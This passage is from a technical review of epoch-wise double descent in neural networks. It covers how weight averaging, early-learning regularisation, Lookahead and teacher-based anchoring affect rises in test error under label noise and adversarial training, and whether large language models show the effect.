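| CIFAR-10-N, 9% | 19.2% | 17.1% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10-N, 17% | 28.6% | 27.1% | 24.8% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10-N, 40% | 46.8% | 46.1% | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100-N, 40% | 58.7% | 54.9% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| Satellite images | 43.2% | 42.7% | 39.9% | 34.9% |

With clean labels, the stopping time made almost no difference. With 17% of the labels wrong, SWA reduced the error by 1.5 points at the single network's best epoch and by 3.8 points at SWA's own best epoch.

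The errors at 40% noise are high partly because the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. A classifier that always predicted the true class would still score about 40% error. Noisy test labels also make a rise look smaller. If the labelling mistakes were spread evenly over the other nine classes, each extra point of true error would add only about 0.56 points to the measured error. Human mistakes are more systematic, so a network can learn that people confuse certain animals and be scored as correct for repeating the confusion. These curves are therefore not directly comparable with Nakkiran's, which used clean test labels.

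The falling learning rate makes the weights jitter less towards the end of the run, which could lower the test error and account for part of the second descent. The satellite experiment is more informative on this point because it included runs with a constant learning rate.

### Late networks combine better

For that experiment, Ranjan and colleagues trained DenseNet121, another standard image classifier, on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images each labelled with one of 62 kinds of building or land use. Most of the labels are correct, so the label noise comes mainly from images that don't contain enough information to determine the category.

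Single networks showed double descent, but with either SWA or ensembling the error fell steadily. In the runs with a constant learning rate, single networks averaged 43.2% error both at each run's best epoch, which was about epoch 15 on average but varied a lot, and at epoch 48. Applying SWA and ensembling gave 38.0% error for networks from the best epochs and 34.9% for networks from epoch 48.

The late networks were no more accurate individually, so their advantage must come from mistakes that overlap less. This fits the idea that they had learned more about the images but also picked up more errors specific to each run. The test error of a single network may not reflect that kind of progress.

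The group estimated that SWA recovered only about half of the ensemble's gain, though the share in the table is slightly smaller, at 3.3 of 8.3 points. Ensembling the SWA networks worked no better than ensembling the ordinary ones, so SWA seems to cancel some of the same errors as ensembling does.

The constant learning rate gave the worst single networks and the best averaged ones. SWA with temperature scaling kept improving in the later epochs only under this schedule. The group suggests that a constant rate leaves more variation between checkpoints, which makes averaging more useful.

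### What averaging cancels

If averaging flattens the rise, that doesn't prove instability caused it, because averaging over the whole run also delays learning. But delay can't fully explain the flattening in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10-N, where Ranjan and colleagues compared how well single and averaged (SWA) networks fitted their training images. While the single networks were getting worse and SWA was still improving, the SWA network fitted the correctly labelled images better than the single network, and the mislabelled ones worse. Delay alone would normally make it fit both worse.

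One proposed explanation is that the wrong labels have an unstable influence on the network. From one epoch to the next, the predicted class changed about twice as often for mislabelled training images as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging tends to cancel changes that keep reversing, so it would remove more of what the network had learned from the wrong labels than from the correct ones.

"Unstable" here means only that predictions change between epochs, which can happen without steps that overshoot and grow. A mislabelled frog image probably lies close to the boundary between two predicted classes, so a small random movement of the weights is enough to flip the prediction. The single networks also fitted the correct labels before the wrong ones, as the structural reading predicts. Random batches could add jitter to this process without causing it.

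The ensemble result is easier to interpret because it involves no delay, since all eight networks averaged at epoch 50 have trained for 50 epochs. If averaging their scores removes the peak, the peak must come largely from mistakes that differ between networks. In the two-feature linear model, by contrast, an ensemble trained on shared data keeps the whole bump. The CIFAR networks shared both their data and their pretrained starting point, so they probably differed mainly in the order of their batches.

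That means random batches contribute to the rise, but it doesn't establish instability. Two networks can memorise the same wrong label smoothly and misclassify different new images as a result. Heckel and Yilmaz's measurements also seem to conflict with the ensemble result. In their network, bias (the error of the average prediction) fell, rose and fell again, so a large ensemble should have kept some of the rise. They used random labelling mistakes and a different network, which may explain the difference.

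Ranjan and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial two-dimensional problem, separating two interlocking spirals of points with 20% of the labels flipped. Between epochs 440 and 1,000, single networks got worse because they fitted sharper spikes around the mislabelled points, while the ensemble of 16 networks improved slightly. However, each network trained on its own random half of the data, so the mislabelled points differed between networks. Averaging would remove much of the effect of those points even if every network had trained smoothly.

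### When averaging or rescaling adds a dip

The opposite happened on the Reddit-12k dataset, where the task is to identify which of 11 forums a discussion thread came from, using only the pattern of who replied to whom. The error of single networks showed no double descent, but the error of the SWA ensemble did.

This result may not mean much. The test set has 1,192 threads, so a change of one percentage point is only about 12 threads. The group also had only one ensemble, explaining that training many independent ones would have taken too much computing. Stopping when the ensemble did best on the validation set gave a higher test error (51.3%) than stopping when the single networks did best (50.3%). On Yelp reviews, where a language model called BERT predicted star ratings, single networks showed double descent in test error and the SWA ensemble didn't, which is the usual result.

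With the noisiest CIFAR-10-N labels, the test loss of a single network showed double descent before temperature scaling but not after. In some other cases, double descent appeared only after scaling. A plausible reason is that growing overconfidence can push the raw loss up for so long that it hides a second fall, which becomes visible when scaling removes the overconfidence. Temperature scaling happens after training, so it can't have caused or repaired any instability, but it can add or remove a second dip in a plot of test loss.

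### Fine-tuning a language model

The same group fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion weights, on 8,850 examples of chat conversations. A conversation can continue in many acceptable ways, so the next word is uncertain even when the data contains no mistakes.

Between epochs 1 and 2, single models began to overfit and got worse at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), while the averaged models got better. The table compares choosing the stopping point before and after combining eight runs with SWA, ensembling and temperature scaling. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

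| Measurement | Best single model | Combined, stopping point chosen before | Combined, stopping point chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.76 | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| Next-token error | 32.8% | 30.2% | 28.9% |
| MMLU score | 46.6% | 47.2% | 47.5% |

The paper describes the MMLU result as an improvement of more than 1.5 times. That figure is the ratio of the two gains, 0.90 points and 0.59 points, and the final scores differ by only 0.3 points. The experiment shows that averaging can postpone overfitting in a language model. It isn't direct evidence about double descent, because the group reports that single models get worse and reports no second descent.

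### The averaged network can still get worse

Morales-Brotons and colleagues followed an averaged network until it overfit. They trained a ResNet-34 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100N, the same dataset of human labels with about 40% noise, but measured accuracy on clean test labels. The learning rate fell smoothly towards zero after a short warm-up. Their EMA had a memory of about 8,000 steps, or 20 epochs.

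The EMA network's test accuracy peaked at 65.15% and then fell to 55.5% by the end of training. The peak came at about epoch 100 according to the text, but the detailed results list stopping points between epochs 82 and 91. Averaging delayed the memorising of wrong labels, but by the end both the averaged and the unaveraged network had memorised all of them.

The unaveraged network showed no such fall, and its accuracy was highest near the end of training, at about 55.5%. The EMA network was far ahead for most of the run but lost its lead because the weights move less and less as the learning rate approaches zero, so the average catches up with the latest weights. In this case, the late rise in error occurred only in the averaged network, and a plot of the unaveraged network alone would not have shown it.

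The EMA network's lead is good evidence of jitter. The EMA network reached 90% accuracy on the correctly labelled training images at epoch 99, when it had memorised 28.8% of the wrong labels. The unaveraged network reached 90% at epoch 142, when it had memorised 68.2% of them. If the EMA network were only lagging behind the unaveraged one, it would not have reached this accuracy 43 epochs earlier.

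A shorter EMA, with a memory of about 1,000 steps (2.6 epochs), reached 64.2%, closing nearly nine of the ten points between the unaveraged network and the longer EMA. By the short-average test from the two-feature example, most of this gap came from fast random movement of the weights. But the gap is between two networks at high learning rates, and we can't infer from its size what causes a mid-training rise.

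### The learning rate decides when memorising starts

The decline of the EMA network could have come from training for too long or from lowering the learning rate. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the same kind of noisy data in two runs. In the first, they stopped lowering the learning rate at the epoch where the EMA network had performed best, and in the second, they kept lowering it. Only the second run overfit, so they attribute the overfitting to the learning rate decay rather than the extra training.

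This result counts against the simplest version of the instability explanation. If overly large steps had caused the decline, smaller steps should have prevented it, but here they caused it. The result matches the experiments by Kodryan's group, in which networks could fit their training data only with small enough steps.

It also counts against a structural reading in which a network memorises wrong labels simply because it has trained for long enough. When the learning rate was held constant, the extra epochs did not cause the rise. Which labels a network learns, and when, evidently depends on the size and randomness of its steps as well as on the data, so a stable optimiser can still control a structural rise.

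The comparison covers only the rest of a 200-epoch run, so slower overfitting at the constant rate might have appeared later. Nakkiran's networks memorised wrong labels at a constant learning rate, though with a different optimiser, much smaller steps and up to 4,000 epochs. A high enough rate might prevent memorising indefinitely or only postpone it, and a much longer run at the constant rate would help show which.

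With clean CIFAR-100 labels, the EMA network's accuracy also peaked before the end of training, at about epoch 150, and then declined as the learning rate fell further. At its best epoch, the EMA network reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the unaveraged network at the end of training. Wrong labels therefore aren't necessary for the decline, though they make it much larger.

### Averages need fresh normalisation statistics

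Averaging weights can also cause a purely technical problem in networks with batch normalisation. During training, these networks rescale their activations using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, and they usually keep running estimates of both for later use. The averaged weights produce different activations, which the old estimates may no longer fit.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that this mismatch could ruin the performance of an EMA with a long memory, even when its weights were good. Recalculating the batch normalisation statistics, by running the training images through the averaged network once more, restored full performance and also improved EMAs with shorter memories. Networks without batch normalisation, including most transformers, don't have this problem.

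If an experimenter doesn't recalculate the network's statistics after averaging, the stale statistics might make the averaged network worse, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that averaging had not removed the rise. Ranjan's group recalculated the statistics where necessary.

With fresh statistics, EMAs with a longer memory peaked higher but later. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, an EMA with a memory of about 500 steps peaked at 78.0% at epoch 137, while one with a memory of 8,000 steps peaked at 79.1% at epoch 166. Changing the memory length therefore changed both jitter and delay.

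Morales-Brotons and colleagues kept five EMAs with different memories during a single run, which takes little extra computation. Researchers could use the same method to run the short-average test on Nakkiran's original recipe, with a constant learning rate and memories ranging from ten steps to a hundred epochs. Ranjan's experiments can't separate fast jitter from delayed learning this way, because their averages always went back to the first epoch.

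### Averaging in adversarial training

Adversarial training is another case where a lower learning rate sets off overfitting. A deliberately chosen change to an image can make a network misclassify it, even if a person would barely notice the change. Adversarial training searches for such a change to each training image and trains the network on the altered version. Robust accuracy is the network's accuracy on test images altered in this way.

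Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, trained a network with 36 million weights on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. They cut the learning rate tenfold after two-thirds of the epochs. Robust accuracy jumped at the cut, then started to fall on test images while it kept rising on training images. Accuracy on unaltered images continued to improve on both sets.

An EMA of the weights gave higher robust accuracy but also overfitted after the cut. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that an EMA gradually forgets older weights, so it can't prevent overfitting for long. Their EMA had a memory of 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs. Fifty epochs after the cut, weights from before it made up less than 1% of the average, with more than 80 epochs of training left.

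Changing the training data worked better. The overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images, and also when they used MixUp, which blends pairs of images, or CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. With MixUp or CutMix, the EMA network's robust accuracy increased during training. Averaging also helped most in the runs that didn't overfit, so cancelling the rise in error is probably not its main benefit. The group's explanation is that averaging works best when it combines networks that are all good but make different mistakes.

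The EMA also caused a brief rise in error. Right after the learning rate cut, the MixUp network's EMA lost some robust accuracy because it combined very different weights from before and after the cut, while the unaveraged network's accuracy jumped.

### How people average checkpoints now

More recent work mostly treats averaging as a way to get the benefits of a lower learning rate with less computation. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested it on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Averaged networks needed, on average, 78% of the usual number of steps to reach a target validation score, and they estimate that this saves about 15% of computing time. The best averages covered around 1% of the training run.

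They also found that averaged checkpoints from a long run performed much like a network whose learning rate had fallen sooner. Averaging added little at the end of runs in which the learning rate fell to zero. Averaging without lowering the rate generally gave worse final results than lowering it. We would expect these results if averaging mainly removes jitter, since a lower learning rate removes jitter too.

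On noisy labels, however, averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate can give very different results. In the CIFAR-100N experiment, averaging at a high learning rate gave 65% accuracy, while lowering the rate gave 55.5%. Both reduce jitter, but lowering the rate also lets the network fit the wrong labels. Ajroldi and colleagues did not study label noise or double descent, so their results don't show how common this difference is.

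In 2026, several developers of language models averaged only checkpoints from a short stretch at the end of training. The model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) combines six checkpoints spread over 125 steps, with more weight on the later ones, and it outperformed every individual checkpoint in that stretch. *Puro-2B* (2026) stopped lowering the learning rate near the end and then took an equal average of six checkpoints from the last 469 steps, but it did not include a matched comparison, so the benefit of that choice is uncertain. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes this averaging as a way to suppress rapid noise in the weights and approximate the result of lowering the learning rate. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) also presents it as an alternative to lowering the rate late in training.

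The gain from averaging seems to depend on how much jitter is left. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) cites earlier experiments on language models in which averaging helped more at high learning rates and with well-spaced checkpoints. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) also cites evidence for the effect of high rates. Ajroldi and colleagues saw no special benefit from higher rates, but in that comparison they lowered the rate to zero by the end. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried 22 ways of merging checkpoints after the learning rate had come down, and found that only small gains were possible, mainly on German tests.

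## Does anchoring training to earlier states remove the rise?

Anchoring can remove a rise in test error by keeping a network from memorising wrong labels. It is unclear whether anchoring also preserves the second descent, because most of the experiments are too short to reach one. The anchor can be the network's earlier predictions, its earlier weights, or a teacher, which is a copy of the network whose predictions serve as extra labels. Some anchors stay fixed, while others are updated with a lag as the network trains and can pick up its mistakes.

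### Anchoring to earlier predictions

Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, and early-learning regularisation (ELR) makes use of this. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, keep a target t for each training image. It is a running average of the class probabilities p that the network has given to that image:

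t_new = βt + (1 − β)p

The network sees each image once per epoch, so with β = 0.7, their setting for random label noise on CIFAR-10, the average has a memory of about three epochs. They then add a term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + μ · average of log(1 − p·t)

Here p·t multiplies the predicted and target probabilities for each class and adds them up. It is largest when the network confidently predicts the class that the target favours, so minimising the loss pushes the network towards its earlier predictions. For one image, the gradient with respect to the score of class c is

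p_c − y_c + μ · p_c(p·t − t_c)/(1 − p·t)

where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

Suppose an image of a frog is mislabelled as a truck, and both p and t give frog 0.9 and truck 0.1, so p·t is 0.82. Cross-entropy alone gives the frog score a gradient of 0.9, so the next step lowers that score. The extra term contributes −0.4 multiplied by its strength μ, which is −1.2 at the μ = 3 that Liu and colleagues used. The total is then −0.3, so the step raises the frog score instead. For a correctly labelled frog with the same predictions, the extra term changes the gradient from −0.1 to −1.3. Without this term, correctly labelled images contribute very little once the network has learned them, so the mislabelled images dominate the gradient.

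This protection depends on how confident the network is. If the target equals the current prediction, the two pulls in this two-class example balance at a frog probability of 0.75. The network moves back towards frog if the probability is higher and memorises the truck label if it is lower. So ELR mainly protects mislabelled images that the network classified correctly and with some confidence before it began to memorise.

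### How well ELR works

The table compares test accuracy with and without ELR. Every result is for a ResNet-34 trained with about 40% noisy labels.

| Dataset | Source of the noise | Cross-entropy | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Depends on the true class | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10-N | Human mistakes | 77.7% | 83.6% |
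| CIFAR-100-N | Human mistakes | 55.5% | 58.9% |

The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, who took the cross-entropy figures from an earlier paper. The last two come from a public leaderboard that Morales-Brotons and colleagues reproduce. The gain on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 20 points with random noise to about 3 with human mistakes. Perhaps the network makes some of the same mistakes early in training as people do, and the targets would then preserve them. An EMA of the weights, without an anchor, did better than ELR on both human-labelled datasets.

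ELR can do more than hold a network at its first minimum. Liu and colleagues also tested ELR+, which adds weight averaging, a second network and MixUp (blending pairs of images). With 50% random noise on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 79.4% accuracy at its best epoch, MixUp alone reached 87.1%, and ELR+ reached 94.8%. ELR+ therefore did far better than an ordinary network stopped at the ideal moment. At 20% noise, the level in Nakkiran's main experiments, MixUp alone reached 95.6% and ELR+ 95.8%, so the anchor might have added only about 0.2 points to what MixUp achieved alone.

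These experiments don't show how ELR affects a second descent. The ResNet-34 runs on CIFAR-10 lasted 120 epochs, or about 42,000 steps, far fewer than in Nakkiran's runs. The network kept learning from the correct labels with ELR, whereas without it the network memorised the wrong labels, and Liu and colleagues report no later recovery.

ELR's success also doesn't suggest that instability caused the memorising. Liu and colleagues prove that even a linear classifier, trained to separate two clusters of points with some labels wrong, first classifies more than 99.99% of the mislabelled points correctly and eventually memorises every wrong label. The proof covers step sizes too small for gradient descent to overshoot and diverge on this loss. ELR also prevented the memorising in a small simulation of the same kind of classifier.

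### When the anchor follows the network

The running average doesn't protect the network by itself. When Liu and colleagues computed the targets but trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the targets eventually fitted the wrong labels too, and their accuracy fell. The average mainly reflects the last three epochs, so predictions from before the network started to memorise soon have little effect on it.

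A more obvious penalty also failed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Penalising the divergence between p and t changes the gradient for each class score to

p_c − y_c + μ(p_c − t_c)

Increasing μ delayed the memorising but didn't prevent it, and the network also classified fewer training images correctly. Judging by the formula, this is because the running average catches up with the network if it settles down, so p equals t and the penalty has no effect. Only the pull of the label is left, so the network can come to rest only when it has memorised that label. The ELR term, by contrast, keeps pulling when p equals t, as in the frog example, where it contributed −0.4 before multiplying by μ.

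A fixed target would make even the simple penalty effective. The network's output would settle at (y + μt)/(1 + μ). For the mislabelled frog with μ = 3, the probability of frog would be 0.675, so the predicted class would stay correct. Anchoring to fixed predictions also worked well in the earlier linear example, where the second descent still occurred. But a fixed target can't improve as the network learns more, and it preserves any mistakes the network had already made.

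The opposite extreme, using the network's current output as the target with no averaging, reduced ELR's accuracy to 38% with 60% random noise on CIFAR-10, compared with about 86% in the main results. In that case, the extra term probably reinforces whatever the network predicts at that step, right or wrong.

### Anchoring to earlier weights

The simplest weight anchor penalises distance from the starting weights. Hu and colleagues' 2019 proof about this penalty describes the fully trained network, so it doesn't predict whether test error would rise and fall during training. In the two-feature linear model, the weights start at zero, so this anchor is the same as weight decay, which removed the peak but left the slow feature almost unlearned.

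Lookahead, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps two sets of weights. An ordinary optimiser updates the fast weights for a few steps, say five. The slow weights, which act as the anchor, then move part of the way towards the fast weights, say half, and the fast weights restart from there.

In the two-feature model, Lookahead leaves the structural rise almost unchanged. With five steps followed by a half-way move, both features learn about half as fast as before, so one still learns more than 40 times faster than the other. The excess risk falls to 3.23, rises to 3.81 and then falls to 3.06. These values are almost the same as in the original run, but Lookahead takes about twice as many steps to reach them.

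The same procedure can stop a simple instability. Suppose that each ordinary step multiplies a weight's distance from its minimum by −1.1. After five steps, a distance of 1 has become −1.61, and moving half-way from 1 to −1.61 gives −0.31, so the distance shrinks in every cycle. After six steps, however, the fast weight is on the side where it started, at 1.77, and the half-way move gives 1.39, so the distance grows. Lookahead's effect on this kind of overshooting therefore depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

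Lookahead with an odd number of steps could help separate the two readings. If it removed a rise even after twice as many steps, fast overshooting would be a good candidate for the cause. Deep networks are less predictable than this linear model, so the result would still need checking against runs with a smaller step size throughout.

### Resetting to an average

*Switch EMA* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that replaces the network's weights with their exponential moving average at the end of every epoch. The optimiser then continues from the averaged weights, so each replacement pulls the run back towards earlier weights.

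Li and colleagues report faster training and better final results on tasks including image classification, object detection, image generation and language modelling. Two earlier methods they discuss also used averages during training, but sped up learning without reliably improving the final network. Their explanation is that the average lies in a broad, flat region of the loss, from which the optimiser can reach a lower point.

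Their mathematical argument describes something simpler than the method itself. It concerns a quadratic loss with random noise, and concludes that resetting leaves less jitter in the weights than either SGD or an ordinary EMA. For a direction with curvature λ and noise of variance 1, the formula for the remaining variance is

αηλ/(2 − αηλ)

where α is the share that the average gives to the newest weights. This is exactly the variance of plain SGD with its learning rate multiplied by α. The match arises because the analysed update averages after every step, which only makes each step smaller. By the paper's own formulas, resetting also beats an ordinary EMA only when ηλ is below 1. When it is between 1 and 2, each noiseless step overshoots the minimum, and the ordinary EMA has less jitter.

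Resetting once per epoch can remove a structural rise. For example, the two-feature model can reset every 391 steps, the length of an epoch in Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 runs, to an average with a memory of 1,000 steps. Measured at each reset, the fast feature then learns about 5.5 times faster than the slow one, instead of 44 times. The excess risk falls to 2.71 after three epochs, lower than either minimum of the original run, then climbs towards 4.0 with no second descent. The bump disappears because, as with the long EMA earlier, the two features overfit at closer to the same time.

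### Why resetting failed in another experiment

Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried almost the same procedure and found no benefit. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with no added label noise, and copied the EMA weights back into the network once per epoch. This lowered final validation accuracy from 75.83% to 74.47%, and both the network and its average were also worse during training. They suggest that the EMA is only a good point near the latest weights, and that it reduces jitter without making real progress towards a better region. After each reset, training on random batches soon brings the jitter back.

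Another possible explanation is that the harm came from undertraining rather than from resetting as such. The EMA had a memory of about 2,000 steps, while an epoch had only about 313, so the average had absorbed little of each epoch's progress by the time of the reset. In a linear model, such resets would make the slowest directions learn about 13 times more slowly.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues also tested resetting more narrowly, on one network and dataset, using SGD with momentum and a learning rate that fell towards zero. Li and colleagues used several kinds of network, both SGD and AdamW, and some much larger datasets. An epoch on a larger dataset usually contains more steps, so an average with the same memory has more steps to catch up before each reset. To settle the disagreement, an experimenter could vary the memory and the interval between resets separately on the same network.

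Neither result bears directly on the mid-training rise. Without averaging, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had no late decline to remove, and the Switch EMA experiments were designed to improve ordinary training. So there is no evidence yet on whether resetting preserves a deep network's second descent or merely holds the network at its first minimum.

### Teachers in adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images, comes closer to a direct test. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that it creates label noise even when every original label is correct. An alteration can make a frog look slightly more like another animal, but the image is still labelled a frog with complete certainty.

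The test for double descent used networks trained for 1,000 epochs on altered CIFAR-10 images at a constant learning rate, with no weight decay. In a large network, test error on altered images fell, rose and fell again. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. These results match the three patterns in Nakkiran's experiments. Training on a fixed set of altered images also produced a clear rise when the alterations were large. Adding random noise to the images did not produce a clear rise, so changing the pixels isn't enough by itself.

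In separate experiments, Dong and colleagues replaced each label with a mixture of the original label and a teacher's predictions. The teacher had the same design as the network but had already been adversarially trained. Its predictions limit how closely the network can fit the original labels, so the method works similarly to anchoring, although the teacher is not an earlier state of the same run.

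The next table gives accuracy on altered test images at the best and last checkpoints, and the gap in percentage points. The "fixed" settings come from a 2021 method by Chen and colleagues, which gives the teacher half the weight. The "tuned" settings come from Dong's method, which sets the teacher's weight and confidence using validation data. The combined method adds a second teacher, trained on unaltered images, and averages the network's weights. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

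| Dataset and method | Best | Last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no teacher | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10, one teacher, fixed | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10, one teacher, tuned | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, combined, fixed | 49.98% | 49.89% | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, combined, fixed, different weight averaging | 49.00% | 48.04% | 0.96 |
| SVHN, no teacher | 47.83% | 39.77% | 8.06 |
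| SVHN, combined, fixed | 47.88% | 46.46% | 1.42 |
| SVHN, combined, tuned | 50.58% | 50.09% | 0.49 |

With the fixed settings, the combined method nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10. Part of it returned when Dong and colleagues changed only the weight averaging, and a larger gap remained on SVHN. Tuning the teacher gave small gaps throughout. The disappearance of the rise in one experiment is therefore as much evidence about the settings as about what caused the rise.

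A teacher copied from the same run worked less well. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) used an EMA of the network's weights as the teacher and relied on it more as training went on. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 5.62 to 3.20 points. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, it shrank from 1.93 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with TRADES, the gap grew from 0.93 to 1.27, but accuracy on altered images was still higher with the teacher at both the best and the last checkpoint.

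This EMA had a memory of only 200 steps, or about half an epoch, so it could overfit along with the network. That may be why Wu and colleagues' method closed less of the gap on CIFAR-10 than Dong's tuned teacher did, though the two methods differ in other ways too. Chen's fixed settings still left a gap of 2.43 points, so a teacher whose weights never change isn't sufficient either.

Dong and colleagues' tuned teacher raised the best accuracy on altered images by 1.7 points compared with training without a teacher, so it did more than preserve the first minimum. Accuracy also held up when they extended the runs to 400 epochs. But they didn't test the teacher in the 1,000-epoch, constant-learning-rate setup that had produced double descent. Their teacher experiments on CIFAR-10 normally lasted 160 epochs and cut the learning rate twice. With a similar schedule over 1,000 epochs and no teacher,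 the second descent didn't clearly appear. They suggest that the very small learning rate late in training may have delayed it.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested anchoring on the standard epoch-wise double-descent recipe. The natural choice is Nakkiran's main ResNet18 experiment with 20% label noise. An experimenter would save the network at its first minimum and continue from there in several copies, each with the same later batches:

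- One copy continues unchanged, to confirm that test error rises and falls again.
- Several copies have a penalty on distance from the saved weights, each with a different strength.
- Another group has the saved network's predictions as fixed extra targets, also at different strengths.
- One copy uses ELR, with a target that moves.
- One copy uses Lookahead with five steps per cycle, and trains for twice as long.

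Every copy needs separate error curves for correctly and wrongly labelled training images, as well as test error on clean labels. If a copy's test error stays flat while the unchanged run's falls below it, the anchor has only kept test error at its first minimum. If the copy's test error keeps falling and ends at least as low as the unchanged run's second minimum, the network didn't need to pass through the rise to reach an error that low.

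The experimenter should also release the anchor in some copies after the unchanged run has recovered. If test error then rises and falls as it did in the unchanged run, the anchor only postponed the memorising. If test error stays low for as long as that rise and fall took, the anchored network has probably reached a region where further training does less harm.

None of these outcomes alone would show that instability caused the rise, because anchors also remove structural rises in the linear examples. The unchanged copy would still need the earlier test with smaller steps. If the rise kept its height with smaller steps but disappeared with an anchor, the anchor would have removed it by changing what the network learned, not by stopping the optimiser from overshooting.

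## Does double descent occur in the large models trained today?

Double descent seems to be rare in the ordinary training of large language models, mostly because they train on so much text that they have little chance to memorise it. When researchers repeat a small amount of text many times, validation loss rises. In some experiments from 2022 and 2023, it then fell again, but in the many-epoch runs from 2025 and 2026 it only rose.

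### The dispute over practical relevance

Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is a surprising edge case that practitioners rarely meet. They say early stopping and other ordinary regularisation remove it, which may be why it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies, which measure how performance changes as models and datasets grow. They cite studies of language models and of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with a similar design. They still think double descent is useful for testing general theories of learning.

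The design of the scaling studies made a second descent unlikely. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, point out that Jared Kaplan and colleagues used early stopping in their 2020 study of language models. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a single pass through the data in their 2022 Chinchilla study. The studies therefore support the claim that ordinary practice avoids double descent, but they don't show that it can't occur in large models.

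Early stopping can easily hide a second descent. In the two-feature example, error reaches its first minimum at step 16 and doesn't fall below that level again until about step 350. A rule that ends training after 50 steps without improvement would stop at step 66, before the peak, and the curve would look like ordinary overfitting.

Liu and Flanigan also doubt that double descent matters in practice. In their slower training settings, the peak returned only when they trained for 200 to 400 times longer than the models needed to reach zero training error, which they consider unrealistic for large models. Even their default runs lasted 1,000 epochs, although most of the models converged within the first 100. But these figures concern the model-wise peak in small models, so we can't infer from them how long a large network would take to go through epoch-wise double descent.

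Wilson is less concerned with how common double descent is than with whether it requires a new theory of learning, and he thinks it doesn't. His explanation uses effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in which the data pins down the weights:

N_eff = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + α)

Here λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and α is a constant. With α = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 give an effective dimensionality of about 1.5. Effective dimensionality rises as models grow towards the interpolation threshold. Past the threshold, many perfect fits exist, and flat solutions take up a growing share of the available space as models grow. Training is therefore more likely to find a flat solution, and both effective dimensionality and test error fall. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, make this more formal. Roughly, they limit test error to the training error plus a penalty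 that is smaller for models that compress well, and flat solutions tend to compress well.

This account explains why a bigger model can beat a smaller one, and Wilson's own comparisons vary the network's width. But a network's size doesn't change during training, so extending the account to epoch-wise double descent would require showing that effective dimensionality rises and falls with test error as training continues. Wilson also says that language models are often not overparametrised, so his theory gives little reason to expect a second descent in them. On this point he agrees with Jeffares and van der Schaar more than it first appears.

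### Why one pass leaves little to memorise

If every batch is new, memorising one doesn't help with the next. The gradient on a new batch is, on average, the gradient of the test loss, so each step of plain SGD lowers test loss on average if the steps are small enough. The structural rise described earlier requires the training and test gradients to conflict, and here they agree. A lasting rise in test loss during a true one-pass run is more likely to come from unstable steps or a change in the training text.

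The average can still hide opposite trends. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed tokens that a model with 6.7 billion weights began to predict less well after the first 10% of its training. Larger models also got worse on these tokens, but only the largest, with 175 billion weights, later improved again. The changes were much milder when the researchers chose the tokens after 40% of training instead.

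Large datasets also contain far more information than a model could store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes models trained on random strings of bits, which contain no pattern to learn, and estimates their capacity at about 3.64 bits per weight. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a model trains on about 20 tokens per weight. If its loss is 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) per token, the text contains roughly 58 bits of unpredictable information per weight, or 16 times the estimated capacity. In the random-string experiments, double descent began where the dataset outgrew the model's capacity, though the curve was plotted against dataset size rather than training time.

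Repeating the training data changes the situation because the model sees the same text often enough to memorise it, and a small dataset can fit within its capacity.

### Repeating a small part of the text

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained language models with up to about a billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. A fixed share of the tokens came from a small subset of text repeated many times, and the rest, usually most of the text, was unique. With a share of 10%, the subset could be 1% of the total repeated 10 times, 0.1% repeated 100 times, or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. The group tried shares from 1% to 90% and measured test loss on separate text.

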